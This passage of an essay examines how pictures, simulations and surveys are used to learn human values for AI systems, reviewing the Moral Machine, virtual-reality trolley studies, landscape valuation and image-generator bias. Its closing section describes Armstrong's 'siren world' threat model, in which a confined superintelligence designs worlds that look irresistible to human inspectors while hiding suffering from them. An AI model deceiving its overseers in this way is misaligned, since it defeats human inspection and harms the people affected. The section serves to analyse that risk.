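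Figoli and colleagues conclude that the images helped people to refine and express their understanding of well-being without fundamentally changing it. That is hard to reconcile with the student who ended up saying well-being wasn't about one person at all. The researchers had set Midjourney to produce varied and unusual images, and each round's keywords came from the discussion of the previous round's images, so a random detail in the first set could shape everything that followed. The researchers acknowledge that the process might steer people, and without a control group they can't say what twenty minutes of conversation alone would have done.

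Pictures can also prompt people without showing outcomes. For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) ran four workshops with 12 people who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks beforehand, participants kept a diary of model responses that didn't fit what they wanted. In the workshops, they used images as metaphors for how they might intervene. The researchers argue that text makes it hard to express abstract and unspoken values. Participants named values at risk, including research integrity and sustainability, and suggested deliberately not using the AI as one way to intervene. This study also didn't train a system.

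*Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning* (Mendez, 2023), a Delft bachelor's thesis, used a more structured approach. Mendez built illustrated screens about healthy living for a future program that would support people's habits. In one situation, someone who wants to drink more water is at a party and could have a sugary drink. Each screen showed a statement, such as that drinking water is socially acceptable, and people chose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A script recorded these as −10, −5, 0, 5 or 10 and summarised how each action related to values such as health and enjoyment.

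Fifteen people each answered 56 questions and then corrected the resulting model of their values. The median number of corrections was zero. This mainly shows that people stood by their answers, since the model was largely a summary of what they had just said, though Mendez takes it as a sign of accuracy. Some participants stressed long-term values in ways that didn't match what they did. A more useful finding is that people rated the healthier choices lower when the questions placed them at a party or in bad weather, so giving "drinking water" a single score regardless of context would sometimes be wrong.

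A few people also tried text, audio and other graphical versions. Their corrections were smaller on average with Mendez's illustrated screens than with either text version, and smallest with audio. This is very weak evidence about whether pictures help, because so few people took part and some versions used different questions.

### When people disagree about the same picture

In the Moral Machine, people mostly disagreed about how much something matters rather than about what matters. Nearly half a million visitors gave their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, but women did so more strongly.

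Differences between countries were larger. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. An average would still get the direction of most preferences right, but it could be wrong about their strength for whole regions. That strength matters when a car must choose between one child and two pensioners.

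Awad and colleagues found that people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters. They suggest that living with inequality may influence people's moral preferences. A car trained on local answers would then protect the rich most in the places where they already have the greatest advantage, and people there probably wouldn't endorse this if someone explained it to them.

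People disagreed about what to look for when judging respect. Blair and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.336 for respect and 0.460 for the crash dilemmas. Participants used 12 different features in total, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One person cared only whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Some thought it was fine to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done it first.

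This explains why the shared network for respect did no better than guessing, despite training on 630 labels. More data from more people might not help, because people may not share a common idea of respect.

In Montréal, people with mobility difficulties typically gave the images lower scores for accessibility or safety. This may be because they notice a step that others overlook, not because they value accessibility more. If so, their scores are better evidence about the square, and averaging them with everyone else's makes the objective worse. In other disagreements, such as whether a square should be lively or quiet, no group has this advantage.

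*LIVS* suggests adapting one image generator separately to different groups. That could work for pictures on people's own screens, but residents share a real public square, so somebody would still need a rule for combining their scores.

### Options to rank or prompts for talking

When people choose between pictures, their answers are easy to encode and compare, and a website can collect millions of them. But people can choose only from what somebody thought to draw. The Moral Machine's designers picked nine factors and two buttons, so more visitors would not have revealed the wish for equal treatment.

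When pictures serve as prompts, people can bring up things that nobody drew, as the student did when moving from body and mind to nature and community. But someone has to interpret what people say, and the answers may not settle conflicts between values. Figoli and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared photo-elicitation with a questionnaire. The photographs produced richer descriptions of values, more closely tied to people's situations. They gave little information about how people would trade one value against another, which a system needs when it has to choose between outcomes.

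The obvious answer is to use prompts first and options afterwards. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (Liao and Muller, 2019) recommends this order for stories. Liao and Muller asked people to complete a story about parents ordering a robot nanny. Open stories like this show which values are at stake, and researchers can then write narrower scenarios, like the trolley problem, to measure them. The Montréal project did much the same with pictures, having residents talk about photographs of real places before comparing generated ones. A few open interviews before the Moral Machine launched might well have revealed the demand for equal treatment.

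Of these projects, only the Montréal one produced an objective that a system followed. Blair and colleagues built reward models that could train an agent but did not train one, and the others produced descriptions of what people value. The Montréal system is an image generator, so following the objective meant drawing different pictures, and residents judged its success by looking at them. To learn whether the objective leads to a good square in real life, a city would have to build one of the designs and ask the people who use it.

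## Do people judge a picture as they would judge the real thing?

Until a city builds one of its designs for a square, it has only residents' reactions to the pictures, and those reactions can mislead it in three ways. A resident might answer differently if asked again a week later, or if she read a description of the square instead of looking at a drawing. She might also like the design every time, in every format, and still dislike the square once she has to cross it every day.

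Someone could vote for a drawing of a public square every time because of its flattering sunset, so consistent answers are weak evidence that people have judged the square itself correctly.

### Asking the same question twice

People can change their answers without making a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks clip 1 with probability 0.731 will give the same answer twice only 61% of the time (0.731² + 0.269²), even if her tastes never change. If she likes two squares almost equally, she'll repeat her answer only about half the time. Those changes do little harm because either square would suit her, but switching between a square she can enter and one she can't is more worrying.

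In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car and had them choose which of two obstacles to hit, including objects, animals and people. A simple model that gave each obstacle a fixed value predicted the choices well, but severe time pressure made the choices less consistent. The researchers take this as an argument for letting algorithms decide in traffic, and it is also a reason not to rush the people whose answers train those algorithms.

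*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes a more extreme case. Drivers in a simulator had two seconds to react to five pedestrians in poor visibility. In one version they could steer past without hitting anyone, but only 62.5% managed it. The others' steering was evidence about their reactions, not about whether they valued the pedestrians' lives.

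### A coastline in numbers and pictures

Economists have tested whether pictures change how much people value a landscape. In *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009) asked 288 students about a stretch of the Norfolk coast with a nature reserve, farmland and mudflats. Each student made 16 choices between the coast as it was and an alternative with different amounts of each type of land and a higher water bill.

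One group saw the areas as numbers of hectares, another watched virtual flights over the coast, and a third had both. The flights were shown on an ordinary computer screen and followed fixed routes so that everyone spent a similar time on them. The researchers worked out how much each group would pay to gain a hectare of reserve and how much they valued not losing one.

| What people saw | Gaining a hectare | Losing a hectare | Gap |
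|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | £0.22 | £0.93 | £0.71 |
| Flights | £0.15 | £0.49 | £0.35 |
| Both | £0.14 | £0.53 | £0.39 |

People often care more about losing something than about gaining the same thing. The flights halved this gap, a statistically significant reduction. Bateman and colleagues suggest that people find hectares hard to imagine, and that when they're unsure how much they stand to lose, they cautiously put a high price on it.

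The difference is big enough to change a decision. Suppose a sea defence would save 50 hectares of reserve and add £35 a year to each water bill. An AI would build the defence if it used the numbers group's value for those hectares, about £47 a year to each person, but not if it used the flights group's value of about £25.

Almost all of the change was in how much people valued losses. The people who saw numbers may have overreacted to the loss, as the researchers believe, or the people who saw the flights may have underreacted because 50 hectares look small from the air. The researchers prefer the first explanation partly because standard economic theory doesn't predict such a large gap between gains and losses. But a smaller gap could also mean that people undervalued the reserve more consistently.

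The flights did make choices less noisy. In the researchers' model, the probability of choosing an alternative is

P = Φ(u / σ)

Here u is how much better the alternative is for that person, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in her choices, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. The estimated noise variance, σ², was 1.94 with numbers, 1.46 with flights and 1.20 with both. If u is 1, she chooses the alternative 76%, 80% and 82% of the time respectively. If she were asked the same question twice, she would give the same answer about 64%, 68% and 70% of the time. The repeat figures assume that the noise is independent each time, which the experiment did not test.

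In a later choice experiment about coastal erosion, Phillips and Marsh (2015) also warn that how the options are presented can affect the results, and that people who don't understand what they are valuing will fall back on simple rules of thumb. They report that visualisation has improved people's understanding.

### Pushing a man off a bridge

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call pushing him the utilitarian choice because it saves the most lives. Most people who read about the dilemma say they wouldn't push him.

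In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave 20 people the footbridge dilemma as text and had another 20 face it on a virtual bridge, using a headset and joystick. Of the readers, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it, while 70% of those on the virtual bridge pushed. In a second study with 60 members of the public, 10% of readers approved of pushing and 63% of headset wearers pushed.

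These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, but the format wasn't the only difference between the groups. The headset wearers had to act, rather than judge an action as the readers did. They also heard a voice suggest pushing the man, and heard the people on the tracks shout for help. In the second study they happened to score higher on a psychopathy questionnaire, although the scores didn't predict who pushed. The researchers did rule out the input device as an explanation, because in a follow-up with 40 readers, those who answered with a joystick responded much like those who used a keyboard.

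Other studies usually find a shift in the same direction, though often a smaller one. Patil and colleagues (2014) had the same 40 people face trolley dilemmas both as text and in a desktop simulation. Niforatos and Vourvopoulos (2020) compared paper with virtual reality, as did *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*. Pucci and Gagliardi give the percentages who made the utilitarian choice:

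| Study | Dilemma | People | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Trolley | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Niforatos and Vourvopoulos | Trolley | 60 | 77% | 82% |
| Francis and colleagues, students | Footbridge | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, public | Footbridge | 60 | 10% | 63% |
| *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* | Footbridge | 107 | 31% | 43% |

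The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size. But another study in the review, which used a modified version of the footbridge experiment with 82 people, again found a large gap, 18% for text and 53% for virtual reality.

A popular explanation is that people push because they can see the five victims, so the bad outcome weighs on them more than the bad action. After the study of 82 people, the same researchers tested this on another 36 by making the harm from doing nothing easier to see and hear, but the choices didn't change significantly. There is decent evidence that the virtual footbridge changes people's responses, but much less agreement about why.

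Format matters far less in traffic dilemmas. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) had 85 people choose whom to spare in dilemmas shown both as text and from a realistic driver's view. About half used a headset and the rest a desktop screen. In a second study, 93 people used headsets and had more or less time to decide. Across all conditions, people spared children about 90% of the time and the elderly about 10%. The clearest difference was that people in the second study valued the elderly more in the realistic version than in the text. The first study was inconclusive on this point.

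Sütfeld and colleagues point out that philosophers designed the classic dilemmas to set moral intuitions against each other, whereas in traffic dilemmas people mostly compare victims. The format may therefore affect people's answers most in hard cases, when they already feel torn, and these are the cases where an AI most needs their guidance.

### Which answer should count?

The percentages can't show whether the readers or the headset wearers gave the better answer to the footbridge dilemma. Both groups may have been sincere. Someone can believe that pushing the man is wrong and still do it when five people are screaming. In that case, an AI meant to do what people approve of would learn the wrong lesson from watching what they do under pressure. But a reader's disapproval may also be a poor guide if she never really pictured the five deaths.

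It is easier to tell whether a format helps when the question has a right answer. Bateman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to use satisfaction ratings to choose the best health insurance plan. They chose an inferior plan 45% of the time, but only 16% of the time when the researchers added visual information. In a study of forest fires, Fiore and colleagues (2009) found that a 3D simulation gave people more accurate beliefs about the risk. These results are good evidence that pictures can help people understand facts, but they don't show that pictures improve people's judgement of what matters.

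There is still a reasonable case for using vivid pictures to ask about values. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in simulated traffic, argues that written dilemmas leave out cues that people rely on in real life and may not arouse the empathy or anger that normally goes with a moral judgement. Readers also imagine the missing details differently, depending on their language and culture. A resident might feel nothing when she reads "poorly lit underpass", but become afraid when she walks through a simulation of it and realise she would never use it. Her fear is useful information about the design, because she would feel it in the real underpass too.

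Vividness can also stir up feelings that shouldn't affect people's judgements. Niforatos and Vourvopoulos used a dilemma about interrogating a terrorist who has planted bombs. In virtual reality, people chose physical torture more often and psychological tactics less often. They probably hadn't learned anything new from the headset about whether torture is right. The researchers also found that virtual reality amplified some biases.

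The evidence that emotion causes these shifts is weak, though. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, about 40% of people called their footbridge decision emotional in either format. Only headset wearers attributed their choice to error or impulse, but they also mentioned the consequences for the people involved more often. The evidence from physical arousal is also mixed. In one study of the trolley dilemma in virtual reality, people with higher arousal made fewer utilitarian choices, while Patil and colleagues found the opposite. Francis and colleagues found that heart rates rose on the virtual bridge but did not predict who pushed.

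The psychologist Artur Domurat argues that virtual reality is worth using when the decision itself involves something it can supply, such as a particular viewpoint, the emotions of the situation or the presence of other people. In his view, realism and vividness are not what matters. By this standard, a city should use a simulated walk to find out whether residents feel safe in the square at night, but a table of information would be enough to ask how much they would pay for the square.

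### Living with the choice

What people think after living with an outcome is a better standard than their judgement in either format, but they can be bad at predicting it. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman surveyed students in the Midwest and Southern California. Students in both regions were about equally satisfied with their lives. But when asked to rate the life of someone similar to themselves, students expected Californians to be more satisfied, largely because of the climate and cultural opportunities.

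Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion. People give too much weight to whatever differs most noticeably between two situations and forget that most of daily life would be the same in both.

Pictures could easily make this worse, since they draw attention to visible differences. Suppose square A looks better than square B by 2 points, but B is quieter, which is worth 3 points to a resident, so B is better overall by 1 point. If pictures make her give appearance three times its proper weight, she'll prefer A by 3 points. She would still prefer B if the pictures exaggerated every difference equally.

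The California study is limited because it compared different people in two places and didn't follow anyone who moved. Californians might also use the satisfaction scale differently, if good weather has raised their standard for a satisfying life.

Levine and colleagues (2012) raised a broader objection to research on how well people predict their feelings. Researchers often ask people beforehand how an event will make them feel, and afterwards how they feel in general. People may think the first question asks how they will feel when thinking about the event, which would make their predictions look less accurate than they are. Other psychologists, including Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, replied that people still overestimate the effect of events when the two questions match.

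If Levine and colleagues are right, residents may predict fairly well how they'll feel when they think about a new square, but overestimate how much it will matter to their lives. Their predictions would then be good enough for choosing between two squares, but a poor basis for deciding whether to spend the money on a square or on better buses.

### Good worlds that look bad

Unfamiliar worlds may put people off even if life in them would be good. Holden Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, argues that descriptions of ideal societies tend to sound dull because they lack conflict and challenge, homogeneous because it's hard to describe people living in very different ways, and alien because so much has changed.

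In Karnofsky's survey of fictional utopias, no complete utopia averaged as high as 4 out of 5, but several single properties, such as nobody going hungry, scored at least 4.5. People agreed more about what to fix than about what the finished world should be like. A complete description also contains more things to dislike, so the low scores don't prove that people were wrong to reject these worlds.

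He suggests thinking of utopias on a spectrum. At one end is today's world without cancer, which is hard to object to but not very exciting. At the other, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many people would find horrible. An AI that learned from first impressions would probably favour worlds near the familiar end. This mistake is fairly safe, but it could rule out large improvements that people would come to value.

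Karnofsky points out that many things about the modern world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, although a person who lived through the changes one step at a time might accept them. The judges who take Hibbard's tours of the future would be like the visitor from 300 years ago. Updating the judges as society changes helps with later decisions, but each new set of judges still has to score futures they haven't grown used to.

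Karnofsky also imagines a world in which people choose between several societies and can choose again later. They might keep the option to leave at any moment, or forget about it and get another choice after ten years. A choice made after living in a society is better informed than a score given after a short tour. But people can get used to bad conditions, so their eventual approval doesn't prove that a world is good. Ten years there might also change their values, which is the problem Hibbard's fixed judges are meant to avoid.

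### Asking more people, or asking differently

Averaging, which Hibbard relies on to smooth out people's inconsistencies, works only when their errors differ. Suppose each resident's score is the right score for the square, plus an error b that everybody shares, plus a personal error with standard deviation σ. If the personal errors are independent, the average of n scores has a typical error of

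√(b² + σ²/n)

If b is 0.1 and σ is 0.2, the typical error is 0.224 with one resident, 0.102 with 100 and 0.100 with 10,000. The extra 9,900 residents make almost no difference because they all share the same bias.

With a majority vote, asking more people can even make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose sunshine in a drawing leads each resident to pick the worse of two squares 60% of the time. A majority vote of 11 residents is then wrong 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Hibbard's judges would all see the future through the same rendering software, so they could easily share errors like this.

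Repeating a question has a similar limit, since asking one resident five times can correct a slip of the mouse but not a mistake she makes every time. She may also remember her earlier answers and try to be consistent. Patil and colleagues found signs of this even when they changed the format between sessions. People who read the dilemmas first often became more utilitarian in virtual reality, but people who began in virtual reality tended to stick to their choices when they later read the text.

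Using several formats can reduce noise, as it did for the Norfolk coast. But the people who saw both numbers and flights valued losses almost exactly as the flights-only group did, so adding numbers did little to offset any effect of the flights. A second format is more useful for showing which answers to distrust. If residents prefer A in pictures but B in a written description, the city should ask them why before training anything on the average.

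More time helps in some cases. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Suter and Hertwig in which people had to answer written dilemmas either within 8 seconds or after thinking for 3 minutes. In dilemmas like the footbridge, the hurried group made fewer utilitarian choices. This shows that a deadline can change the result as well as add noise, though it doesn't prove that the slower answers were better. Time to think could help a resident notice that a square has no ramp, but it is less likely to help her predict how the square will feel after ten years.

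A city could find errors that everyone shares only by comparing people's predictions with their later experience. It could ask residents to rate drawings of a square before rebuilding it, then ask the same people to rate the real square a year or two after it opened. If they had consistently overrated fountains and underrated shade, the system could correct for this the next time. This correction would be most reliable for similar squares, and nobody could make one for a society that no one has lived in.

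## What can a picture not show?

Even if a city could correct every bias in how residents react to drawings, and its drawings showed exactly how the new square would look, residents would still miss much of what matters about it. Each row of this table describes two squares that would look the same in a picture.

| What is missing | One square | Another that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mental states | The people on the benches are enjoying the quiet | They are lonely and have nowhere else to go |
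| Consent and rights | The market traders accepted an offer to move | The police evicted them |
| How it came about | Residents chose the design | The mayor chose it to please a donor |
| Probability | The square will almost certainly turn out like this | There is an even chance that the money runs out halfway |
| Effects elsewhere or later | Traffic falls across the city | Traffic moves to a street with a school, and the drains fail in ten years |
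| What the city gave up | The city had money to spare | It closed a library to pay for the work |

More pictures would help with some of these. The city could show the street by the school, the square flooded ten years from now or the boarded-up library, but only if somebody thinks to draw them.

A picture of an outcome cannot show how probable it is, so the probability has to be given as a number. Suppose a resident scores a grand square at 0.9, a plain one at 0.7 and a half-built site at 0.1. If the grand design has an even chance of running out of money and being left half-built, its average score is 0.5, so the plain design is better if the city is sure to finish it. But she would pick the grand one if she saw only drawings of the finished squares. The system can avoid this by asking her to score each possible result separately and weighting the scores by probability, as Hibbard's equations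 do. This method still ignores any dislike she has of the gamble itself.

A photograph partly reveals people's mental states through their faces and posture. But the people in a drawing of a future public square aren't real, and whoever made the drawing chose their expressions, so their smiles don't show how people would feel there.

### Two identical squares

More pictures of the finished square will never show whether people consented to it. Suppose squares A and B are identical down to the last paving stone. Residents agreed on A after a year of meetings, while the council imposed B after they had voted against it. Let R(A) and R(B) be the pictures of the two squares, and let f be any rule that turns a picture into a score. Then

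R(A) = R(B), so f(R(A)) = f(R(B))

No function f of the image alone can rank A above B. Because f gives both squares the same reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% chance that someone prefers A, even if 95% of residents would prefer A once they knew the history. Using a more complex f or collecting more judgements won't correct this error.

Some people may think only the finished square matters, and they can rank A and B equally. But a system that scores pictures applies their view to everyone, much as the Moral Machine's two buttons gave people no way to choose equal treatment. A trader may also have a right to her pitch even if everyone else prefers the picture without it, and a high average score doesn't cancel that right.

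An obvious response is to show a video of how the square came about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a reward function that scores one moment at a time can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each moment includes the promise. A utility function can, because it can score a whole sequence of events. Similarly, if the city promised to keep an old tree and then felled it, a video running from the promise to the felling would show the broken promise, which a picture of the treeless square would not.

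A video of the residents' meeting might show every hand going up, but not whether people voted freely or feared losing their homes. A free vote and a coerced one can therefore look identical on video, just as two squares can. Longer videos make this less likely, because fear usually leaves some trace, but they also take longer to judge.

An AI could also influence what residents want before they vote. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that get compliance by shaping what people want. If an AI spent two years showing residents flattering pictures of paved squares, their vote for paving might look just like a choice they had made on their own.

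### Ratings without reasons

A score also leaves out the reason for it. Suppose two residents both say that trees would add 0.4 to their score for the square. One loves trees, and the other only wants the shade. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each x is something else she cares about, and Impact measures how much o helps or harms it. For an x that either happens or doesn't, the paper's formula simplifies to

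Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o))

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Suppose the resident who wants shade values a cool square at 1 and a hot one at 0, and thinks trees would raise the chance of a cool square from 0.3 to 0.7. The impact is 1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.4, which is her whole rating. For the resident who loves trees, r(o) is 0.4 and the impact is 0.

Now the city proposes canvas awnings that would cool the square as well as the trees would. The resident who wants shade values them at 0.4, and the one who loves trees values them at 0. A system given only their identical ratings of the trees can't predict this difference, or that the resident who wants shade would lose interest if the trees were saplings that gave none for fifteen years.

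De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't express that she values one because of the other. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI that knew how people's values support one another could infer many values that nobody had expressed. For example, we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because we know people value their health.

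This would be very useful for judging futures, since nobody can look at pictures of all of them. But the paper offers a formula and no experiment, and its examples are easy. Most people want to avoid flu and scorpions, whereas residents may disagree about whether a square should have a market or a lawn even when they share many deeper values. People may also want something because of a false belief. De Font-Reaulx asks, without answering, whether an AI should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he thinks it is harmless. A city would face the same question about a resident who wants a fountain because she wrongly expects it to cool the square.

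*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants a place that is open and that is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship. Likewise, a resident may want a square to be easy to clean and to be a place where strangers talk to each other, but her score for a picture combines the two.

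*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls a preference a "thin" concept because it records only that one option ranks above another. Concepts like beauty and health are "thick", meaning that they both describe something and praise it. The paper argues that treating them as weighted features of an outcome oversimplifies them. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do. Similarly, to judge whether a square is welcoming, one has to imagine who might come and how others would treat them, which a count of its benches doesn't show.

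Researchers often use preferences in place of values without saying what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define "values". The researchers had assumed that such papers would include a definition, so they had not originally planned to check for one. They selected and scored the papers themselves, so another team might get somewhat different results.

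### Can preferences supply what is missing?

A defender of preferences can answer much of this. An outcome can include facts that a picture doesn't show, such as how a decision was made. A utility function can score "this square, which residents agreed to" above "this square, which the council imposed", even if the squares look identical. Further preferences can also reveal people's reasons. If the city asks both residents about awnings, it will learn that only one of them wants shade.

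Both answers are correct, but they make the preferences harder to learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that assigns more value to apples than to oranges would explain this, but so would one that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Unless we limit which functions are allowed, we can't rule out the second from the data.

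The number of possible questions also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that a square can have or lack make 1,024 different squares and 523,776 pairs. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers need some idea of what people value before they can choose which pairs to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, they would have to know that integrity matters when telling the truth conflicts with being kind.

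Another answer is to correct the preferences. Researchers have proposed using the preferences people would have if fully informed, removing the effects of bias, or asking which preferences people want to have. Edelman and colleagues reply that each correction depends on a judgement that preferences can't supply, such as what counts as full information. This is true, but preferences aren't unique in this, because an interviewer who asks about values also has to decide which answers to take seriously.

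Sometimes a choice does not reflect a preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing Lisbon over Barcelona. An AI that sees only the choice can't tell whether the person prefers Lisbon or found the two impossible to rank. The paper still predicts that preference-based methods will remain important, partly because there is so much data on what people do.

The defence works better for preferences than for pictures. A resident can prefer the agreed square to the imposed one only if she knows which is which, and she can't learn that from a picture.

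### Drawing a successful person

Drawing a value also loses information. A sentence about success, for example, can mention several ways of being successful, but an image usually shows only one. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measures how little image generators vary the scenes they produce.

The researchers took 70 values, mostly from a standard list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and wrote two prompts for each, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Four image generators each drew every prompt 50 times, which made 28,000 images. A vision-language model described every image, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model labelled the groups with 56 broad situations, such as office work.

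To measure variety, the researchers calculated an effective number of situations:

N = 1 / Σ p²

Here p is the share of images that show each situation. Suppose a generator draws ten pictures of success, with eight in an office, one on a running track and one in an exam hall. Then N is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. N is much closer to 1 than to 3 because most of the pictures show an office. If the pictures were spread equally across the three situations, N would be 3.

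For the 21 values with comparable data from people, the average effective number was 3.46 for the generators and 15.20 for people. A man in a suit at an office desk appeared in 62.8% of the generated images of success. People's most common answers for success included sports training (11.9%), exams (8.0%) and career advancement (5.3%).

The man at the desk was also the most common image of a healthy person, an obedient person and a law-abiding one. Someone who likes the picture could therefore be approving of success, health or obedience. For social justice, the most common image was a man in armour fighting with a sword in a city.

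The comparison with people probably exaggerates the gap. The human figures come from an earlier study in which 441 people in the UK and India typed two to seven typical situations in which each value was important to them. That question encourages varied answers, whereas the generators received the same short prompt 50 times. Asking 50 people to describe one successful person each would be a fairer test. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues themselves call the comparison an approximation.

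The prompts also asked for "a person", but this could explain only part of why most images showed someone alone. When the researchers instead asked for "an image representing success", and used the same wording for the other values, the share of images showing one person fell from 90.4% to 78.4%.

Nobody judged the images, so the study can't show whether a narrow range of pictures distorts what people tell an AI about their values. But it suggests that a city asking a generator for "an inclusive square" may get the same few scenes repeatedly, leaving residents unable to vote for any others.

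The researchers also tried to widen the range by having a language model write 20 alternative scenes for each of the narrowest values. Adding these scenes to the prompts raised one generator's effective number of image types from 3.3 to 18.7. Much of this increase was inevitable, because 40 of the 50 images in each new set came from the alternative scenes. The fix is practical, but it makes the range of what else success might look like depend on the language model's output.

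### Combining pictures with words

Captions are the simplest way to add what a picture lacks. With "residents voted for this design" under A and "the council overruled residents" under B, people can tell the squares apart. The reward model has to receive the captions too, because if it gets only the images, it will still predict an even split.

Some evidence suggests that added information changes how people judge the same pictures. In *What Really Works?*, 371 forest visitors said which they preferred of several photographs showing different ways of managing a forest after an attack by the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees. Without any information, 15.1% preferred the forest where managers had felled some trees and planted new ones, compared with 32.6% of visitors who received information as photographs and text.

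The researchers were testing messages meant to influence visitors' preferences, so the change doesn't prove that visitors understood the forest better. A city's captions would raise the same doubt. "The council overruled residents" and "the council settled a long dispute" could describe the same decision, and residents might score the square differently depending on which caption they read.

Narration can convey mental states that a caption would reduce to a phrase. A trader could describe what it was like to lose her stall, and a widower could explain why he comes to the square every morning. The city can record real people if the square already exists. Otherwise somebody has to invent the speaker, so residents are partly judging the script.

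Interactive exploration, as in Hibbard's tours, lets a resident follow the diverted traffic or come back after dark. But she has to think to look, and the simulation has to include what she is looking for. More immersive formats can also change people's answers in unexpected ways. In the forest study, only 4.3% of visitors who received the information in virtual reality preferred the forest where managers had felled some trees and let new ones grow naturally, compared with between 16% and 25% in the other groups, including the one with no information. We can't tell from these percentages which group understood the forest best.

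Several viewpoints can reveal physical problems that one picture hides, such as a step that blocks a wheelchair or a corner that is dark at night. But each design would need 24 pictures to show four viewpoints, by day and by night, at three different dates. Few residents would study 48 pictures carefully to choose between two squares, and the pictures still would not show whether the traders agreed to leave.

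The most direct way to learn the reasons behind people's ratings is to ask them. In Klingefjord and colleagues' method, a chatbot interviews someone about what they pay attention to when making a choice, then writes a "values card", a short list of criteria the person values for their own sake. The cards can show differences between people who use the same word. Of three people who value honesty, one might attend to the strength of the evidence, another to how others could misread their words, and the third to whether they are being true to themselves. A similar interview about the square could also ask residents what they wanted to know that the pictures didn't show.

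When Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt it represented them well. The trial was about how a chatbot should answer divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. It didn't use pictures, and the team left the training of a model on the results for later work.

Written reasons can also mislead. Edelman and colleagues warn that unstructured text lets slogans and passing tastes count as values. A more serious problem is that people can readily explain choices they did not make, as many did in the swapped-photograph experiment that Hibbard cites. Klingefjord and colleagues reduce this risk by asking about choices people have made in their own lives.

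A city could treat each reason a resident gives as a prediction about what else she will like. If she says she wants trees for the shade, the city can show her a square shaded by awnings instead. If she dislikes that square, her reason was wrong or incomplete. The city could combine this check with photo-elicitation, which uses pictures to start a conversation.

With enough captions and interviews, the pictures may add little. A city could test this by giving one group of residents only the pictures, another only the words, and a third both. The method is still mainly visual if removing the pictures changes people's answers more than removing the words. By this test, the Norfolk survey was mainly visual, because adding numbers to the flights barely changed how people valued losses.

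Pictures can affect answers to some questions in a survey more than others. They may largely determine which layout residents prefer. But when residents compare the agreed square with the imposed one, the pictures are identical and only the words differ, so the city could leave the pictures out of that question.

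## What goes wrong when a system searches for the outcome that looks best?

Even if every picture of a future square is accurate and nobody tampers with the cameras or with residents' values, a system that searches for the design residents will like best can choose a bad one. Residents judge a square by what they notice, and a longer search is more likely to find a design that is excellent in everything they notice and poor in other ways.

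### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, begins his argument by imagining an evil superintelligence that people have confined. It can only design future worlds and present them to human inspectors, along with a plan for creating each one. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan brings about exactly that world. The AI can therefore do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present.

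Armstrong expects the system to design a siren world, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but conceals terrible suffering. In his example, the world looks complicated and rather frightening at first, but hints at something worth exploring. As the inspector explores, the world seems to confirm her half-formed ideas about a good life, and each doubt leads her to another reason to approve. The suffering is in a part of the world too complex for her to follow. It can stay hidden because even careful inspectors check far less than a whole world contains.

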